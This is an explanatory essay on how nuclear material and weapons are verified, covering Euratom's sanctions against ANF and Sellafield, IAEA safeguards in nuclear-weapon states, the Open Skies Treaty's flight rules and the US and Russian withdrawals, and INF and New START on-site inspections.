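The European Commission has put only one company under administration, Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which made reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany. *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990 relating to a procedure in application* (1990) describes how ANF lost track of some uranium. On 8 May 1990, workers took a box of uranium pellets off a pallet and left the pallet outside, near the store for empty containers. The pallet still held three boxes of low-enriched uranium weighing about 147 kilograms.

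Three days later another employee, who was preparing 72 empty containers for shipment to ANF's American parent company, mistook the forgotten containers for empty ones and replaced their radioactivity labels. The uranium went by lorry to Luxembourg and then by air to Seattle. On 15 May staff at the parent company's plant in Richland, Washington, found it during a routine radiation check, and ANF told the Commission the next day. Matching shipments with receipts cannot detect a mistake like this, because nobody declares the shipment.

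The Commission accepted that ANF had made an honest mistake. The company's stock differed from its books by only about 0.1 per cent. But the Commission thought a warning was too mild and placed ANF under administration for four months, for safeguards matters only. The administrators could see every document, enter every office and give managers and staff any instruction the administration required.

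ANF challenged the decision in October. It argued that the Commission could simply have sent inspectors, but it did not object to the administrators finishing their work. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) put the sanction into immediate effect on 7 December, with only two weeks of the four months left.

An international body had thus put its own appointees in charge of part of a company in a large state, but everyone involved had cooperated. ANF reported itself, and the regional government had already ordered tighter security at the plant. The federal government helped to choose the administrators, as the treaty requires. It could have tried to protect ANF by withholding its agreement, which would probably have stalled the sanction.

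### A warning to Sellafield

Sellafield, a large nuclear complex on the coast of north-west England, holds plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. In February 2006 the European Commission warned its operator, British Nuclear Group Sellafield, about the quality of its accounts and reports. The *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83* (2006) covers the whole site, including the THORP reprocessing plant. The Commission did not find that any material was missing or diverted. The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* reported that the operator had four months to fix the problems and another six to prove that the changes worked.

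The operator went to court in April, before those deadlines began to run, and its appeal automatically suspended the warning. The two sides then paused the case, met regularly and agreed on a programme of specific improvements. Commission staff checked the results on site. The Commission repealed the warning in August 2009, three and a half years after issuing it. This account of the settlement comes from the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r. uchylającej decyzję Komisji* (2010), the Polish version of the official notice.

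The Commission got the better accounts it wanted at a plutonium site in a nuclear-armed state. But it had to bargain for them, because a lawsuit was enough to suspend even its mildest sanction. It also had to wait three and a half years, which is a long time for reliable plutonium accounts.

Mildenstein's list in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin contains eight sanctions between 1990 and 2006: the ANF case and seven warnings. Four of the warnings went to operators in Britain and one to an operator at Cadarache in France, though the Commission never published the French one. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* (2021) added a warning to a Portuguese research centre with incomplete declarations and unreliable accounts. Nuclear weapons did not protect France or Britain from sanctions on their civil operators. But all nine decisions were against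 operators, so they are little evidence of what the Commission could do if a government were hiding material.

### Where the inspectors have to stop

Article 84 exempts material "intended to meet defence requirements" while it is being specially processed for that purpose, and afterwards if it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. Inspectors can therefore follow uranium through a French civil plant, but they cannot follow it once the government sends it for military processing, which the treaty does not forbid. The exemption also extends to military uses other than weapons, which ABACC's inspections cover.

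The European Commission once took Britain to court for failing to report its plans for dismantling a military reactor in London. The European Court of Justice (2005) ruled that the Euratom Treaty does not cover military installations. The dispute was about radioactive waste, but the ruling leaves the Commission little legal ground for asking to see a weapons site.

Euratom inspected Britain's civil sites heavily. According to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017), more than 100 facilities and other holders of nuclear material came under Euratom safeguards. In 2014 Euratom carried out about 220 inspections, using around 1,000 person-days. Inspectors were at Sellafield three weeks out of every four and visited enrichment plants monthly, but they visited some holders of small stocks only once in several years. The IAEA could choose any site from Britain's list of civil facilities,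 but it chose far fewer than Euratom inspected, including the plutonium stores at Sellafield and the enrichment plant at Capenhurst.

### Britain's replacement for Euratom

Britain left Euratom on 31 January 2020, but the old arrangements lasted until the end of that year. Euratom had supplied Britain's main inspectors, kept the national accounts of civil nuclear material and passed Britain's reports to the IAEA. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British regulator, took over at 11 p.m. on 31 December. It had planned a system as effective as Euratom's and with the same coverage, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT*.

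A new agreement with the IAEA took effect on the same day. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2024) requires Britain to list its civil facilities and lets the IAEA designate those it wants to inspect. Britain may remove a facility from the list or withdraw material for national security reasons if it gives advance notice. If Britain obstructs inspections by repeatedly refusing inspectors, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

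The British regulator may be as thorough as Euratom was, but it belongs to the state whose plants it inspects. In its 2017 factsheet, the British government described verification by international inspectorates, independent of the country concerned, as a fundamental principle of safeguards. International inspectors now routinely inspect only the sites that the IAEA designates, so other governments have less independent evidence than before that Britain's civil material stays in civil use.

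France is now the only nuclear-armed state in Euratom, and the newest safeguards regulation refers to a "nuclear-weapon Member State" in the singular. The regulation took effect in July 2025 and replaced one from 2005. *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) describes the main changes the European Commission proposed. Operators of complex installations must declare their designs earlier, so that builders can allow for safeguards from the start. Reporting duties depend more on the strategic value of the material, and operators must submit their declarations electronically. Inspectors can ask larger operators for an up-to-date electronic list of everything they hold. The rules also extend to disposal sites for waste and used fuel. These changes should improve civil accounting, but a Commission regulation cannot change the defence exemption, which is in the treaty itself.

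### Why nuclear-armed states invited the IAEA

IAEA inspection of nuclear-weapon states began in response to a commercial complaint. In 1967, during the NPT negotiations, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that only states without weapons would have to accept safeguards. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their industrial secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would face neither risk.

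On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. According to the US State Department's history of the American agreement, *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, the two offers helped persuade the main industrial states to accept the NPT. The United States shared the burden of inspection but accepted no limit on how it could use its nuclear material.

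The IAEA could not afford to accept the offers in full. The United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together, so inspecting all of theirs would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants with advanced designs and those that mattered in international competition. The IAEA adopted these criteria, which suited the commercial purpose of the offers but would make less sense for an agency trying to find out about weapons.

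The United States has sole authority to decide which of its facilities go on the list of those open to inspection. Only the IAEA chooses which listed facilities to inspect, though it must avoid treating similar American companies unequally. The list had more than 200 facilities when the agreement took effect in December 1980. The IAEA began with two power reactors and one fuel factory. Until 1988 it changed its selection about every two years, each time choosing two different reactors and another factory, which spread inspections across the industry. It could also ask other listed plants for their designs and nuclear material accounts without inspecting them routinely.

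The inspectors did see some sensitive technology. From 1983 to 1985 they worked at a centrifuge enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, where they could enter the centrifuge halls unannounced a limited number of times. The United States took the plant off the list after cancelling the project and removing the nuclear material. In 1993 President Clinton promised to place material no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards, and the agency soon began checking highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford. A voluntary offer can therefore cover material from a military stockpile, but only after the owner has declared it surplus.

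### Narrower terms in Russia and China

The American and British offers cover all civil facilities except those with a national security role. The Soviet Union offered much less in *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985 between the Union* (IAEA, 1985), which still applies to Russia. The Soviet government described its offer as "an act of good will" covering several nuclear power stations and research reactors. The IAEA can choose only from the facilities that Moscow designates, and Moscow needs no security reason to leave one out.

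China was the last of the five to make an offer. Its 1985 announcement surprised delegates at the IAEA's annual conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The agreement followed in 1988, and the IAEA published the official Spanish text as *Acuerdo concertado el 20 de septiembre de 1988 entre la República Popular* (1989). China also designates the plants from which the agency may choose. Unlike the American and Soviet agreements, this one contains no commitment to use the same inspection procedures as at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. It refers only to the procedures in its own text, which follow the usual pattern, so the practical difference may be small.

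The five states differ more in their Additional Protocols, which each has signed in its own version. The American, British and French protocols allow the IAEA to make visits beyond its routine inspections, known as complementary access, but the Chinese and Russian protocols do not.

Hiroshima for Global Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, took these figures for the end of 2019 from the IAEA's annual report:

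| State | What the IAEA may choose from | Facilities under IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Listed facilities, with exclusions for national security | One store |
| United Kingdom | Listed facilities, with exclusions for national security | One enrichment plant and two stores |
| France | Certain civil material, under an agreement shared with Euratom | One fuel factory, one reprocessing plant and one enrichment plant |
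| Russia | Plants designated by Moscow | One store |
| China | Plants designated by Beijing | One power reactor, one research reactor and one enrichment plant |

That makes 11 facilities in five countries. The IAEA had 14 under safeguards in India alone. India is a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, and it has a different type of agreement, which covers specific plants and materials and bars their use for any military purpose. The United States had made one of the broadest offers, but the agency was applying safeguards at only one storage facility there. Money is part of the reason, since the American, Soviet and Chinese agreements all discourage the IAEA from spending more on them than their purpose requires. The agency does not publish how many inspections it makes in the five states.

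### How much does a clean result prove?

In its yearly conclusion about the five states for 2024, the IAEA found that safeguarded material at the selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A state can therefore withdraw material for military use without changing this conclusion, provided it follows the procedure. In its statement for 2019, the agency added that France, Russia, Britain and the United States had withdrawn nothing from the selected facilities. It did not include China, which suggests that China had withdrawn material, as its agreement permits.

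Euratom gives stronger evidence about France, because its inspectors cover all civil material there and a court can enforce their powers. A French operator would find it hard to remove a significant amount of civil plutonium from a declared plant unnoticed. But the French government has little reason to try, since it has its own military facilities. The other four states also have little reason to try, so the lack of known diversions does not show that inspectors could catch a nuclear-armed state that was determined to cheat.

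Neither Euratom nor the IAEA can tell from these inspections how many warheads a state has, how much material it has made for them or whether a military plant is still producing more. Civil inspections could support an agreement to limit weapons by making it harder to use civil plants as a hidden source of material. For this to work, the state would have to give up its right to withdraw material at will, and someone would have to inspect its military plants too.

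## How did the Open Skies Treaty let rivals and small states observe the largest powers?

Members of the Treaty on Open Skies could not declare any of their territory off limits, so foreign crews could fly over and photograph even military sites, which Euratom's inspectors cannot enter. The treaty had 34 members at its height, including the United States and Russia. Denmark had the same right as the United States to photograph Russian bases, though it could make fewer flights. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, but the treaty remains in force without them.

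### From Eisenhower's offer to the first flights

In July 1955, before there were satellites, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, to show that neither was preparing a surprise attack. The Soviet Union refused because it regarded the flights as spying and thought the Americans would gain more from them, according to *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), a US Congressional Research Service briefing.

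President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989. By then both countries had spy satellites, and the aim had shifted towards building trust. Bush widened the offer to all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Talks opened in Ottawa in February 1990, and governments signed the treaty in Helsinki in March 1992.

The treaty came into force only on 1 January 2002, because Russia, Belarus and Ukraine took until 2000 or 2001 to ratify it. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004) count nearly 400 test flights in the meantime in *Open Skies*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Russia made the first official flight in August 2002, and members had made more than 1,500 by late 2019.

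### One flight, from notice to photographs

If Norway wanted to fly over Russia while both were members, the *Treaty on Open Skies* (text on Likumi.lv, Latvia's online law collection) required it first to give the other members a list of up to 400 people who might take part in its flights. Russia could reject anyone on the list.

Norway then had to give Russia at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived, and tell every other member at the same time. The notice named the crew and the aircraft and gave the approximate length of the flight, but not its route. Russia had 24 hours to acknowledge the notice.

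When the aircraft landed, Russian officials checked that covers still blocked its cameras. The covers opened only from the outside, so the crew could not secretly take pictures on the way in. The Russians could then inspect the aircraft and its sensors, but had to finish at least four hours before the observation flight.

The Norwegians handed over their route at least 24 hours before take-off. It could pass over any point in Russia, including airspace normally closed as dangerous, but the aircraft could not circle a site or cross its own track, and it had to stay at least 10 kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty. Russia had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It could propose changes only for reasons such as bad weather, an unusable airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules. If the two sides still disagreed eight hours after Russia received the plan, Norway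 could call off the flight without using up any of its quota.

Two Russian monitors and an interpreter could fly with the crew. On larger aircraft or longer flights, another monitor could sit at each sensor's controls. The crew could not transmit images from the air. The flight had to end within 96 hours of the team's arrival in Russia, unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

After the flight, the two sides sealed the film together. Whichever state developed it had to let up to two officials from the other watch every step, from opening the container to making copies. If there were two original negatives, the state that had not supplied the aircraft chose which one to keep, which made it risky to tamper with either.

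Russia received a copy of the images. Norway had to send every member a report on the flight within seven days of leaving, and any member could order copies of the images at cost.

A host had at least four days' warning of a flight and one day's warning of its route, far more than the two hours that Brazil's naval enrichment plant gets. The host could postpone an exercise or move equipment indoors, but it could not hide an airfield. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, concluded that the flights were suited to observing fixed installations and slow changes in them, but were no use for tracking fast troop movements. Spitzer, a physicist at Hamburg University, also co-wrote the 2004 UN study.

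### When the host supplies the aircraft

The host could insist that visitors use the host's aircraft. This protects a host that fears hidden equipment on a foreign plane, but visitors may then worry that the host has weakened the cameras.

When the host supplies the aircraft, the treaty requires it to fit every agreed type of sensor, at the highest quality the rules allow. The visitors may inspect the sensors before the flight and put a representative at each set of controls. They still choose the route, and they can keep an original set of the images. The aircraft must also be able to cover at least half the planned distance without refuelling, so the host cannot disrupt a long flight by supplying a short-range plane. Usually, though, the observing state brought the aircraft.

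### How many flights each state could make

Each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may make over others. The active quota cannot exceed the passive one, so a state that wants to observe others must also let them observe it. Graef (2020), in a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, noted that the quotas roughly follow the size of a state's territory.

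The treaty also limits how much of one state's attention another can take up:

most flights over one host = ½ × min(A, P), rounded up

Here A is the observing state's total active quota and P is the host's total passive quota. The United States had a full quota of 42, and Russia and Belarus shared a quota of the same size, so the United States could make at most 21 flights a year over them. That left at least half of the flights over Russia for other states. Denmark, with a quota of six, could make at most three.

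Members share out the active quotas every year. The treaty contains the first distribution, which negotiators drew up in 1992 with a temporary ceiling of 75 per cent of the full quotas:

| Party | Flights it must accept at full quota | Flights it could make in the first distribution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 8 over Russia and Belarus, and 1 over Ukraine shared with Canada |
| Russia with Belarus | 42 | 26, of which 4 over the United States |
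| Denmark | 6 | 1 over Russia and Belarus, and 1 over Poland |
| Portugal | 2 | None |

The distribution allowed 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, 20 of which went to states other than the United States. Only Russia and Belarus had flights over the United States. Any two members had the right to equal numbers of flights over each other, but did not have to use it.

At American urging, NATO members agreed not to fly over one another. Spitzer records that Hungary and Romania even had to end a separate flight agreement they had made in 1991. In 2017 Russia used its whole quota of 42 flights on NATO states, seven of them over the United States, while the Americans made 16 flights over Russia and Belarus. The treaty therefore gave small states a regular view of Russia, while the United States was open to inspection mainly by Russia.

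### How small states saw more than their quotas

One flight a year covers very little of a country as large as Russia. Small states saw more by sharing aircraft, flights and images.

A member without its own aircraft could borrow or lease one from another member, and two or three states could observe together. Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021) explains that a joint flight counts against the active quota of each state taking part, but only once against the host's passive quota. Three states observing Russia together would thus use only one flight from its passive quota of 42. In 2017, Ukraine took part in three shared flights over Russia, led by the United States, Canada and Sweden.

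The right to order images mattered more. Denmark could buy pictures from any flight over Russia, including American ones, and would know from the mission reports which flights had taken place. Its quota limited where it could send aircraft, but not how many images it could obtain. Dunay and colleagues saw this as a deliberate contrast with spy satellites, whose owners decide who sees the pictures.

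The Baltic states each used their yearly flight to observe the neighbouring Russian military district. Some other small members did not want the images. Spitzer wrote that the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg), for example, accepted flights over their territory but made none of their own, because they valued contact with other armed forces.

### Why the cameras stop at 30 centimetres

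The treaty limits still and video cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate in the picture. According to Spitzer, the negotiators wanted observers to recognise types of military vehicle and aircraft, but not to learn technical details such as the shape of a tank's antenna.

Whether a camera meets the resolution limit depends partly on how high it flies. A camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 2,000 metres up would resolve roughly 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres. Each camera therefore has a minimum height, which experts work out by photographing black and white bars on the ground. Other members can send experts to check an aircraft and its sensors before it makes any treaty flights. States may use only sensors that all members can buy.

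The treaty also allows heat-sensing cameras with a resolution of 50 centimetres, which can work at night, and radar with a resolution of 3 metres, which can work at night and through cloud. Members had not put either into use by the end of 2021, so flights took place by day with ordinary cameras, which could not photograph anything under a roof. Washington and Moscow relied on ground inspections under their nuclear treaties to look inside weapon sites.

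### Did satellites make the flights unnecessary?

The United States and Russia had spy satellites from the start, and in 1992 most analysts agreed that the Americans would learn little from the treaty that they could not already see. For other members, the flights' advantage shrank as commercial satellites improved. In 2004 the best commercial satellite images had a resolution of 60 centimetres, and the treaty aircraft took much sharper pictures. By 2018 the best commercial satellites had matched the aircraft, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American think tank, has since put the satellites slightly ahead, at 25 centimetres.

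Spitzer listed the Baltic states, Finland, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Turkey and Ukraine among members without their own reconnaissance satellites. They could buy commercial satellite images, but an aircraft can fly below the clouds and take the route its crew chooses, while a satellite has to follow its orbit. France, Germany, Italy and Britain used the flights to supplement their satellite images.

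The images were also hard to dispute, because officials from the observed state had been on the aircraft, could watch the processing, and had a copy. A government that shows a satellite picture may have to persuade others that it is genuine, and may not want to reveal how good its satellites are. Between April and July 2014, during the fighting in eastern Ukraine, Western states made about 20 flights over the Russian side of the border, and every member could obtain the images. *Closing the Open Skies* (Kertysova, 2021) argued that images of the conflict had helped to disprove false claims about it.

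Open Skies flights still had an advantage over satellites in 2020, but a smaller one than in 2002. It came mostly from shared evidence and regular contact between officers, and less from the detail of the pictures.

### Disputes over territory, aircraft and cameras

The longest dispute was about Georgia. Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states after its war with Georgia in 2008. In May 2010 it rejected the route of an American–Romanian flight that would have come within 10 kilometres of Abkhazia. The treaty's 10-kilometre rule justified this refusal only if Abkhazia was a state outside the treaty rather than part of Georgia, which is a member. In April 2012 Georgia responded by banning all flights with Russian participation over its territory, a step the treaty does not provide for either.

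The dispute between Russia and Georgia eventually stopped regular flights for all members. The members' joint commission in Vienna decides by consensus, and Georgia would not accept any distribution of flights for 2018 that gave Russia one over Georgia. Under the treaty, a state's distribution from the previous year should stand if members cannot agree on a new one, but no regular flights took place in 2018. They resumed in 2019 after Russia dropped its request to fly over Georgia. The Congressional Research Service instead attributes the lack of flights to an American objection to new Russian cameras. That objection reached its peak in September 2018, months after flights had stopped, so Georgia's refusal is the better explanation.

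Flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, caused another dispute. In 2014 a Polish aircraft flew back and forth over the region, and Russia said this had endangered civil air traffic. Russia then limited the length of flights there to 500 kilometres. Other members said that the treaty did not allow this and that the limit reduced how much of the region they could observe. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also lists Russian limits on flights over Chechnya and on flight altitude over Moscow.

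The United States responded in 2017 by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight stays for Russian crews at two air bases. Russia then barred American aircraft from some of its airfields. These restrictions kept the burden on each side even, but they also reduced what both could see. In February 2020 Russia did allow Estonia, Lithuania and the United States to make a joint flight of 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. The reasons are unclear, according to Davis's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Russia may have been trying to influence the American debate about leaving.

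Hosts sometimes refused whole flights. *Treaty on Open Skies*, a chronology by the American security organisation NTI, records that Russia cancelled an American flight in April 2014, when its troops were active near Ukraine. Turkey, a NATO member, refused a Russian flight in February 2016 along the Syrian border and over airfields with NATO aircraft. In 2019 Russia refused to let Canada and the United States fly over a military exercise. It cited flight safety and said the Americans had turned down an alternative time. Hosts were most likely to refuse when there was recent military activity to see, which is when a flight would have been most useful to the observer.

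Digital cameras caused a different kind of argument. In 2014 Russia became the first country to have a digital system certified. Some American military and intelligence officials warned that better cameras could make up for weaknesses in Russia's satellites. In 2016 three committee chairmen in the House of Representatives asked President Obama to keep the digital cameras out, but his government approved them. In 2018 the American delegation was the only one that did not immediately sign the certificate for two new Russian aircraft. The worry had some basis, because digital cameras are easier to use and their images are easier to process. But the cameras still had to meet the 30-centimetre limit, and the treaty already had a way to test them.

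### Washington leaves, then Moscow

On 21 May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the treaty in six months unless Russia returned to full compliance. It cited Russian restrictions on flights near the Georgian border and over Kaliningrad. Janes, a defence publication, also mentions restrictions on an Open Skies refuelling airfield in Russian-occupied Crimea. The administration said that American satellites took better pictures and that Russian flights over important infrastructure endangered national security. The exit took effect on 22 November.

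When reports of an American exit first appeared in 2019, Russia had seemed to rule out leaving in response. Only 14 per cent of its flights were over the United States, and it could still photograph American bases in Europe. But other NATO members could still fly over Russia, and Moscow suspected they would give their pictures to Washington.

In November 2020 Russia asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not pass on images and would let its flights continue to cover all American bases. The treaty already restricted images to members and to the treaty's purposes, but Russia could not check what a NATO government did with its copies. On 22 December it demanded legally binding acceptance of these terms by 1 January. Graef reports in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that 16 European members rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking.

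On 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it would begin to leave the treaty, but hinted that it might stay if the United States rejoined. President Biden had criticised the American exit as a candidate, but rejoining would normally have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and his State Department thought it would send Russia the wrong message. In May 2021 his government told Moscow that it would not return. Putin signed the withdrawal law in June, and Russia's exit took effect on 18 December. Some of the remaining members said they intended to keep the treaty going, but *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer, 2021) reported concern that it might lose its purpose without Russia.

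The sharing of pictures that helped small states also made the treaty fragile. Because every member can order every picture, a state that leaves may still get pictures from allies that remain. If it does, the observed country is giving information to a rival that no longer provides any in return.

### Who had the better case?

The American government was right that it could do without most of the pictures. Its two aircraft dated from the 1960s and had broken down on several missions, and the Defense Department had requested $222 million in 2018 to replace them. In a joint statement of May 2020, twelve European governments, ten of them in NATO, shared the American concern about whether Russia's restrictions complied with the treaty.

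But the same governments regretted the American decision and said they would continue to use the treaty. No other member thought the Russian restrictions were serious enough to endanger it. The disputed areas were a small part of Russia, and American crews could still fly over most of the rest. The State Department counted almost three times as many American flights over Russia as Russian flights over the United States.

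The US withdrawal also did little to reduce the danger from Russian cameras. It ended a few Russian flights a year over American territory, but Russia kept its satellites, its access to commercial images and its right to fly over American forces in Europe. A group of 16 retired European commanders and defence ministers, including a former head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, had warned of this imbalance.

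The allies' case also had a weakness, because they could not be sure that Russia would have kept its territory open even if the Americans had stayed. Ten years of talks in Vienna had not reopened the Georgian border strip, and because the treaty depended on consensus, the allies had little means of forcing Russia to comply. From November 2020, Russia made no flights of its own, and its Covid quarantine rules for foreign teams made timely flights over Russia almost impossible.

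Even so, opponents of the US withdrawal probably had the better case. The treaty was of modest value to the United States, but leaving it put at risk observation flights that several US allies could not replace. The strongest argument for leaving was that Russia should face consequences for breaking the rules, yet much of the harm fell on the allies on Russia's border.

### A treaty without its largest members

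The treaty still has 32 members in 2026. Its consultative commission meets monthly in Vienna (OSCE, *Open Skies Consultative Commission*). Bosnia and Herzegovina chaired a review conference there in October 2025 (Karimkhanov, *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna*, 2025). Eight Nordic and Baltic members used their closing statement to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine (Permanent Mission of Iceland in Vienna, *OSCC Review Conference*, 2025).

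The treaty's members now have much less to observe. Almost a third of all flights used to go over Russia and Belarus, and more than half of Canada's did. Of the 32 remaining members, 28 now belong to NATO, whose members do not fly over one another. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Kertysova noted in 2021 that Bosnia, Georgia and Ukraine had received more than 40 per cent of the flights by European members and Canada, which seemed a reason to carry on. Since then, Russia's full-scale invasion has made much of Ukraine too dangerous for unarmed observation aircraft.

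Belarus said at the 2025 conference that it still took part in the commission's meetings, according to Belarus.by, the country's official website. But it had always relied on Russian aircraft, and all the treaty's airfields for the two countries were in Russia. It planned neither to make nor receive any flights in 2022.

Aircraft are also scarce. At the end of 2021 only eight members had certified ones, Bulgaria had stopped flying its own, and Sweden was about to stop leasing its aircraft to others. Germany lost its first Open Skies aircraft in a mid-air collision in 1997, and its parliament did not fund another until 2015. Fiorenza (2021) reported in Janes that the replacement, an Airbus, was the first Open Skies aircraft to carry an infrared sensor. It made its first certification flight in the autumn of 2021, a few weeks before Russia left the treaty.

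## How did Washington and Moscow check each other's weapons without seeing their design?

Washington and Moscow sent inspectors to each other's missile bases and factories from 1988 to 2020 to check what Open Skies cameras could not capture. The inspectors weighed and measured missiles, and later counted the warheads on them, which the host kept covered. This worked mainly because the two governments had agreed to limit things that an outsider can count. They also tried to develop machines that could examine a secret object and show only whether it passed a test, but no arms control treaty has yet relied on one.

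### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

Moscow had long resisted on-site inspections, and in 1963 a full ban on nuclear tests failed partly because the two sides could not agree on how many to allow each year. Mikhail Gorbachev dropped that resistance in the 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and President Reagan signed in December 1987, banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

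A total ban is easy to check in one way, because a single missile proves a breach. But the Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, according to an official American history, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

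The treaty therefore let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the factory gate, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant. The first 24 arrived on 2 July 1988. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors reached Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Moscow wanted equal rights, although Magna did not pose the same problem of lookalike missiles.

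At Votkinsk, Soviet officials had to declare every shipment large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage. American inspectors weighed and measured the railcar, and let it go if it was too small or too light. If it held a missile, they could use an X-ray machine to measure the second stage inside the canister. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister to have opened and look inside, though the missile had to stay in place. Every attempt to hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister therefore risked exposure.

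The X-ray machine caused the most serious dispute. American experts declared it ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials still objected to its safety procedures, its operating rules and the way the Americans stored images on tape. On 1 March they refused to let the inspectors scan a railcar, which then waited under American watch for more than a week. On 9 March Soviet officials moved it out without a scan, but first opened the canister at the American commander's request. The right to open a canister gave the Americans a fallback during the dispute. Two more missiles left that day, measured by hand but not X-rayed. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant, and the machine was in use by the end of the month.

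The Moscow Times (2012) describes a 13-year American mission at the Votkinsk missile plant under the INF Treaty. Monitoring there continued under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, until it expired in December 2009. Russia refused to renew it. The next treaty, New START, only required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could look for it.

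### A New START visit, from landing to count

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Each side could make 18 visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places such as storage sites, repair plants and test ranges. By October of the treaty's second year, the Americans had made 14 of their 18 visits and the Russians 12, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

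Up to ten American inspectors landed at one of two agreed airports and had four hours to name the Russian missile base they wanted to visit. Russia had another hour to freeze activity there, which meant nobody could remove missiles, open a closed silo or start work on warheads. Russia then had 24 hours to bring the team to the base.

When the American team arrived, the Russian escorts gave its leader a written list of the missiles at the base and the number of warheads on each. The leader then chose one missile for a warhead count, so Russia had committed itself to a number for every missile before it knew which one the Americans would check. At a bomber base, the leader could choose up to three aircraft. If more than half of a base's land-based missiles were away, the team could leave without losing one of its yearly visits.

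Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the inspectors then watched the silo open, usually from no more than 50 metres away. Russian crews could move the missile's front section, which holds the warheads, to a closed room and prepare it out of sight. The inspectors first checked that the room contained no other warheads, then guarded or sealed its exits.

The crews could cover each warhead. Inspectors could see the covers beforehand and measure the hard ones, which made it difficult to hide two warheads under one cover. Each inspector could then look at the front section for up to 15 minutes, from within five metres. The number of covered shapes had to match the number on the list. Afterwards the team searched the room again, in case someone had taken a warhead off the missile and left it there.

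The host controlled nearly everything else. If the Americans wanted a photograph of something suspicious, a Russian escort took it with a Russian camera. The inspectors could talk to base staff only through the escorts, and neither government could publish its inspectors' findings without the other's consent.

### Proving that an object is not nuclear

A missile may also carry objects that are not warheads, such as decoys. If the escorts declared such an object non-nuclear, they had to convince the inspectors, and they could use a neutron detector to do so. Plutonium gives off neutrons, so a reading no higher than the natural background suggests that the object contains no plutonium.

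The escorts first measured the background twice, at least 50 metres from the missile. They then measured the object twice, at a point that the inspectors chose. The object passed if its average reading was no higher than

B + 4√B, rounded up

B is the average background reading. With a background of 100 counts, the object passed at 140 or below. Radiation counts vary by chance, and the gap between two such averages typically varies by about √B, so a harmless object would fail only about once in 30,000 tests. Inspectors recorded any failure, but under the annex a failure does not count as proof of a weapon.

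This test keeps the detector away from the warheads' secret design. The escorts could move the warheads elsewhere or put up shields to stop their neutrons from reaching the detector. The test can miss highly enriched uranium, which emits very few neutrons. Sandia Lab News, the newsletter of the American laboratory that designed the detector, explains that the laboratory first built it to tell banned missiles from permitted ones under the INF Treaty. New START's negotiators used the same measurement for a different purpose.

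### Limits that inspectors could check by counting

The INF Treaty banned certain missiles entirely, and New START limited the number of deployed missiles, bombers and warheads. Neither treaty limited the explosive power of a warhead, the accuracy of a missile or the amount of plutonium a state owned. All of these matter in a nuclear war, but inspectors would have had to learn much more about the weapons to check such limits.

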